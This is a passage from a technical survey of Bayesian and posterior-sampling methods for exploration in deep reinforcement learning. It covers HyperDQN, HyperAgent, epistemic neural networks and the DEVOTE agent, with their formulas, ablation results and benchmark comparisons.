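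The formula also approximates the inverse covariance by its diagonal, which makes the distribution too narrow when the errors in different weights are correlated. It multiplies ε as well as fᵢ by n, so the variance of a weight like u₂ falls as 1/n even though the agent has learned nothing about it. A true prior would contribute a fixed amount of precision however many steps the agent takes.

The method adds one gradient pass per update and stores one extra number per weight. Tests covered 468 variations of small tasks, with 30 seeds each. The method matched an ensemble of 20 networks with prior functions while using a twentieth of the parameters. On the 62 variations that test exploration, plain DQN barely beat random behaviour. On a 30 × 30 deep sea, the agent reached the treasure in more than 70 percent of its 10,000 episodes.

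When components were removed one at a time, the score dropped sharply if the agent computed its labels from the trained weights instead of sampled ones, even though every weight was still random when it acted. One likely reason is that the maximum over sampled values is, on average, higher where the values are more uncertain. For two actions with equal estimates and independent errors of standard deviation 1, the average sampled maximum is 0.56 above the estimates. Sampling therefore raises the labels of states that lead to uncertain ones, which works like an exploration bonus. BDQN doesn't get this increase because its labels use posterior means.

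Replacing the network's Leaky-ReLU units with ordinary ReLU units also hurt performance badly. Ordinary ReLU units have zero gradient for negative inputs, which Schmitt and colleagues think interferes with the posterior. This may be because, under the formula, a unit that is inactive on all the data has fᵢ = 0 for its incoming weights. Those weights then get the largest possible variance, so a random draw can switch the unit on with extreme weights. Plain DQN did no better with Leaky-ReLU units than with ordinary ones.

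Noisy labels are also a problem. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the error, so noisier labels make fᵢ larger and the distribution narrower, whereas in Bayesian regression more noise widens the posterior. This narrowing may explain why exploration suffered when the setting for the variance of returns was too high.

### Hypermodels and HyperDQN

A hypermodel takes a random vector z, called an index, and outputs weights for the value network. Each z gives a different value function, so the agent can sample any number of them. In the simplest version the weights are b + Az with z ~ N(0, I), which makes them Gaussian with mean b and covariance AAᵀ. If z instead picks one column of A at random, the hypermodel is an ensemble.

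The original hypermodels, from 2020, generated the weights of every layer. According to Li and colleagues, this fails in deep Q-networks because the signal explodes at the start of training. A layer with d inputs needs initial weights of about 1/√d to keep the signal the same size, but the weights a hypermodel generates start at around 1. With 512 inputs, each layer multiplies the signal by about 23, and three layers multiply it by about 12,000.

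Their agent, HyperDQN, uses the hypermodel only for the last layer:

Q(s,z) = φ(s)ᵀ(b + Az) + φ₀(s)ᵀ(b₀ + A₀z)

with a separate b and A for each action. The second term is a fixed random prior function with its own untrained features φ₀. The agent trains φ, b and A together, keeps one z for a whole episode, and doesn't use ε-greedy exploration.

The training noise has to depend on the index. The agent assigns each stored transition a random unit vector ξᵢ and adds σ_n zᵀξᵢ to its label in the loss. For a given z, each transition therefore keeps the same noise every time the agent replays it. Li and colleagues prove that in the linear Gaussian case the optimized hypermodel has exactly the posterior mean, and its covariance equals Σ plus an error that averages zero over the choice of ξᵢ. The error arises because the noise is slightly correlated across transitions, with a typical correlation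 of 0.18 if the vectors have 32 entries.

Ordinary independent noise doesn't work because it averages out in the loss, leaving only the variation from the prior function. In the example with nine visits to (1,0), the variance there would be 0.01 instead of 0.1. After 99 visits, it would be 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

HyperDQN largely solves the problem of changing features. It has no separate matrix Σ that goes out of date, because each gradient step adjusts φ and A together on replayed transitions. But the trained part still uses the same learned feature map φ for every index.

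The fixed prior function partly hides this. Suppose φ merges states A and B by giving them the same features, so the trained part has the same value in both for any z. At A, the trained part has learned to cancel the prior function. At B, it therefore subtracts the prior's value at A, leaving the difference between the prior's values at B and A. If those two values are independent with variance 1, the variance at B is about 2, whereas last-layer regression gave 0.01. The agent therefore still treats B as new. But this uncertainty comes from the random features φ₀, and its size doesn't reflect how plausible it is that A and B should be merged. When the merge had a probability of 0.99, the correct variance was 0.049.

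The table shows the median over 49 Atari games of each agent's best score during training, as a percentage of a human expert's.

| Agent | Frames (millions) | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| HyperDQN | 20 | 110 |
| NoisyNet (learned noise on the weights) | 20 | 91 |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 20 | 82 |
| OB2I (exploration bonus) | 20 | 50 |
| OPIQ (exploration bonus) | 20 | 37 |
| DQN | 200 | 93 |

Taking the best score during training favours agents with erratic results. Adding ε-greedy to HyperDQN made it worse, so keeping to one sampled value function seems to matter. HyperDQN had the best scores on five of nine levels of Super Mario Bros, but it failed on Montezuma's Revenge. Li and colleagues attribute this to scarce rewards, which leave little feedback for learning features. A shared feature map would be expected to do worst under these conditions.

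### HyperAgent

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into an agent called HyperAgent in *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling*. It has the same structure, with one learned φ, a linear hypermodel for the last layer and a fixed prior function. The main change is in the labels. HyperDQN uses the same index for a prediction and its label, so each index has its own complete value function. HyperAgent draws an index for each state and uses the next state's index in the label, so noise about later states enters the estimates for earlier ones, as in RLSVI.

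The theory covers one-hot features, where the hypermodel acts as a visit counter. After n visits to a state and action, the vector that multiplies the index is

(βσ₀z₀ + σ(z₁ + … + z_n)) / (n + β), β = σ²/σ₀²

where σ₀ is the prior scale, σ is the noise scale and z₀ to z_n are independent random unit vectors. The cross terms average zero, so the expected squared length is

(β²σ₀² + nσ²)/(n + β)² = σ²/(n + β)

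This is the regression variance with λ = β. Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the length stays close to this value for every state, action and episode. The number of entries in the vectors needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem size and the number of steps, so the agent can track its uncertainty without storing a matrix or a large ensemble.

They also prove a regret bound of the same order as RLSVI's. The proof requires initial estimates of at least H, the episode length, and a noise scale of at least √6·H, which is about 49 for episodes of 20 steps. It also assumes that the agent solves its regression to convergence before every episode. The practical agent takes gradient steps on small batches and learns its features, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

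On the deep sea benchmark, HyperAgent solved grids up to 120 × 120, and the number of episodes it needed grew linearly with grid size. The other agents, including HyperDQN and an ensemble with prior functions, did not scale this way within the limit of 10,000 episodes. Because the states are one-hot and therefore easy to tell apart, the benchmark tests how well an agent propagates uncertainty more than how well it learns features.

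On 26 Atari games with 2 million interactions, HyperAgent had an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 1.22, where 1 is human level. A double DQN with the same settings and the same network apart from the last layer scored 0.70, and a standard double DQN scored 0.13. The settings account for about half of the gain over the standard agent, so the gap from 0.70 to 1.22 better measures what the hypermodel and its training contribute. HyperAgent also beat other approximate posterior sampling methods and Rainbow, a strong DQN variant, on seven of the eight games that are hardest to explore.

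### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network adds a trainable network f and a fixed random network g, and both take an index z as an extra input. Training minimizes

E[(f(x,z) + g(x,z) − y)²]

averaged over the data and the index. An ensemble with prior functions fits this definition, with z as the number of the member. HyperDQN has a similar form but adds noise and a penalty to the loss. How much uncertainty remains in an unvisited state depends on how far the data determine g there.

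Diaz-Bone and colleagues studied how such networks fail as value functions. Their agent, DEVOTE (September 2026), combines remedies for three failures: uncertainty that disappears between groups of data points, a prior that interferes with learning rewards, and networks that lose the ability to adapt.

**Uncertainty between clusters of data.** On a one-dimensional problem with three tight clusters of 50 points, both an ordinary ensemble and one with random ReLU networks as priors became confident in the gaps, where their predictions were poor. Over such a short range, a random ReLU network is nearly a straight line. If the prior is g(x) = x, all labels are zero, and the data lie at x = 2 and x = 8, the trainable network must output −2 and −8 at those points. The simplest function that fits is −x, which also cancels the prior at x = 5.

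The remedy is a prior made of random waves:

g(x) = √(2/m) Σ cos(ωᵢᵀx + bᵢ)

with m random frequencies ωᵢ and phases bᵢ. If the frequencies are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ, g behaves approximately like a draw from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel of length-scale ℓ. At ℓ = 1, the prior's values at 2 and 5 have a correlation of only 0.01, so cancelling the prior at one point has almost no effect at the other.

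Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tested this on eight regression datasets, removing the middle third of one variable's range from the training data. The detection score measures how well the uncertainty separates badly predicted points in the gap from ordinary points, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection score | Correlation between uncertainty and error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 |
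| ReLU prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Wave prior, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Wave prior, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The wave prior was better at detecting unfamiliar points, which is mainly what an exploring agent needs, but the ordinary ensemble was better at ranking errors by size. The setting ℓ = 0.25 had the best detection score of those tried, so the wave prior's advantage in detection may be somewhat smaller on new data.

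**A prior that leaks into the rewards.** As the discussion of bootstrapped targets explained, the trainable network has to fit the fixed prior as if it were part of the reward. The modified reward is

r̃ = r + γg(s′,a′,z) − g(s,a,z)

If the prior's values at two states are independent with variance 1, r̃ has a standard deviation of about 1.4 even when every reward is zero. Along a path, the discounted prior terms sum to −g(s₀,a₀,z), so a network that fit r̃ perfectly would learn Q − g and the prior would do no harm, but real networks fit r̃ imperfectly.

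DEVOTE therefore splits the value into b + R + c + g and trains the first three parts separately, as described earlier. Only the base network b doesn't depend on z. The losses are:

- base network b: (r + γb(s′,a′) − b(s,a))²
- corrector c, which cancels the prior: (c(s,a,z) + g(s,a,z))²
- residual network R, which propagates the remainder: (γ(g + c + R)(s′,a′,z) − R(s,a,z))²

The labels use slowly updated copies of the networks. If the fitting were perfect, the sum of the three solutions would also solve the original joint problem. Real networks fit imperfectly, and the separate losses stop one component from compensating for another's errors.

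At its fixed point, R + c + g is the expected discounted sum of the leftover g + c along the path. The sum keeps the signs of the leftovers, so it handles both cases that caused trouble for variance recursions. In the loop, the same leftover repeats at every step, so at γ = 0.99 the sum is 100 times a single leftover, which gives the full variance of 10,000v. Along a chain of independent states, leftovers of opposite sign partly cancel, as independent errors should.

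Diaz-Bone and colleagues tested the separate losses by freezing a partly trained policy on a simulated cart and pole and learning only its value. The separate losses gave more accurate values than the joint loss, and their uncertainty better distinguished visited from unvisited states and better matched the size of the errors. On Cheetah, a simulated running robot, this held only for length-scales of 2.5 and above. Both methods still predicted values badly in parts of the rarely visited region.

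The final DEVOTE agent discards the signs and propagates |g + c|, which explored better. But this overstates uncertainty, as summing exploration bonuses does. If g + c has a standard deviation of 1 at each of 100 independent steps, the signed sum has a standard deviation of 10, while the absolute values add up to about 80. The agent also averages over the index instead of sampling it, so it explores by optimism rather than Thompson sampling.

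Every visit makes a state less novel, so the exploration objective keeps changing. Neural networks trained on a changing objective can gradually lose the ability to adapt, which is known as loss of plasticity. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, the agent explored one corridor, then stalled before visiting the other. A growing share of its policy network's neurons had become dormant, meaning that their average activity was at most 5 percent of the average for their layer.

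The remedy is a soft reset, which periodically mixes the weights with a fresh random initialization:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

DEVOTE resets only the residual network and the exploration policy, every 250,000 steps with λ = 0.5, so the base network keeps what it has learned about the task. Stronger resets generally increased the share of the maze that the agent visited. A moderate reset nearly eliminated dormant neurons, but the agent still explored too little, so they can't be the only cause.

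### DEVOTE's results

DEVOTE trains two policies. One maximizes the base value, and the other maximizes the rescaled base value plus the novelty terms and collects all the data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared it with four baselines built on the same underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC):

- SAC alone, which explores through the randomness of its policy
- random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent where a network predicts a fixed random network badly
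- Thompson sampling with an ensemble and ReLU prior functions
- SOMBRL, which uses the uncertainty of a learned model of the environment

Three of the environments had no rewards, so the measure was how much of the state space the agent visited. DEVOTE covered the most in a spiral maze and on Cheetah, and it matched the best baseline on a 50 × 50 deep sea. Thompson sampling did well in the maze but added little elsewhere. RND helped on the deep sea and Cheetah but failed in the maze.

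In the other two environments, the rewards taught a useful skill, but following them was not enough to complete the task. In one, a four-legged robot earned rewards for moving towards a goal behind a wall. In the other, a robot arm earned rewards for lifting a cube but got no hint about where to put it. DEVOTE had the highest return in both. RND was the only baseline reported to solve the first task, but it explored less than SAC on the second.

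Removing any one component reduced coverage in the maze and on Cheetah. Soft resets mattered most in the maze, while the wave prior and the changes to propagation mattered more on Cheetah. On the deep sea almost any prior worked, because the states are one-hot.

The experiments use five environments with compact state descriptions instead of images, with five seeds each, and none of the baselines uses last-layer regression. The results are good evidence that each remedy is useful, but they don't show how DEVOTE would compare with BDQN or Successor Uncertainties.

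DEVOTE (Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration) also makes less of the network uncertain than its name suggests. It has a single base network, so its uncertainty doesn't include disagreement between learned value functions. The corrector isn't trained on rewards, so the uncertainty measures how novel the input is and, like φᵀΣφ, doesn't depend on the labels. The uncertainty also doesn't benefit from features that ignore irrelevant detail, such as the background in Breakout. The corrector's target has no noise, so a few visits may cancel the prior even if the reward is so noisy that its mean is still uncertain.

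### Problems that remain

Making the whole network random doesn't remove the difficulties with bootstrapped targets. Schmitt and colleagues' agent needed sampled labels as well as random weights. In the epistemic networks, the prior entered the labels, which caused a problem that doesn't arise in ordinary regression. The upward bias from taking a maximum over sampled values also remains. This bias can encourage exploration, but its size depends on the number of actions and the correlations between their errors, and it can persist at states the agent rarely revisits.

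Choosing the prior becomes harder. Last-layer regression has one prior scale σ_p, whereas a random network also implies assumptions about how quickly values change between states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues chose ℓ separately for each environment by measuring exploration there. The best value was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 on Cheetah, and the choice strongly affected coverage. A rapidly varying prior preserves novelty between nearby states, but in a space with many dimensions it is harder for the corrector to cancel, even where there are data. An agent facing a new task would need extra interaction with the environment to run such a sweep.

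Before the first reward, the prior and its generalization almost entirely determine the agent's behaviour, so a more complete posterior can't make up for a poor prior. Osband and colleagues left open which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning and whether an agent could learn them from other tasks.

The table compares the methods with plain last-layer regression.

| Method | What is random | Learned feature maps | How uncertainty about later states reaches earlier ones | Extra cost |
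|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer regression (BDQN) | Last-layer weights | One, treated as known | It doesn't, because labels use posterior means | Under 1 percent more computation |
| Ensemble with prior functions | All trained weights, plus one fixed network per member | One per member, unless members share layers | Each member computes its own labels | Up to 20 times the parameters |
| Epistemic value estimation | All weights, around one solution | One, with small variations | Labels use sampled weights | One more gradient pass per update |
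| HyperDQN | Last-layer weights, plus a fixed prior function | One, trained with the last layer | Prediction and label share an index | A larger last layer and several indices per update |
| HyperAgent | Last-layer weights, plus a fixed prior function | One, trained with the last layer | Labels use the next state's index | A larger last layer and several indices per update |
| DEVOTE | Fixed priors and the networks that cancel and propagate them | One for the value estimate | A separate network adds up later novelty | Two more trained networks and a second policy |
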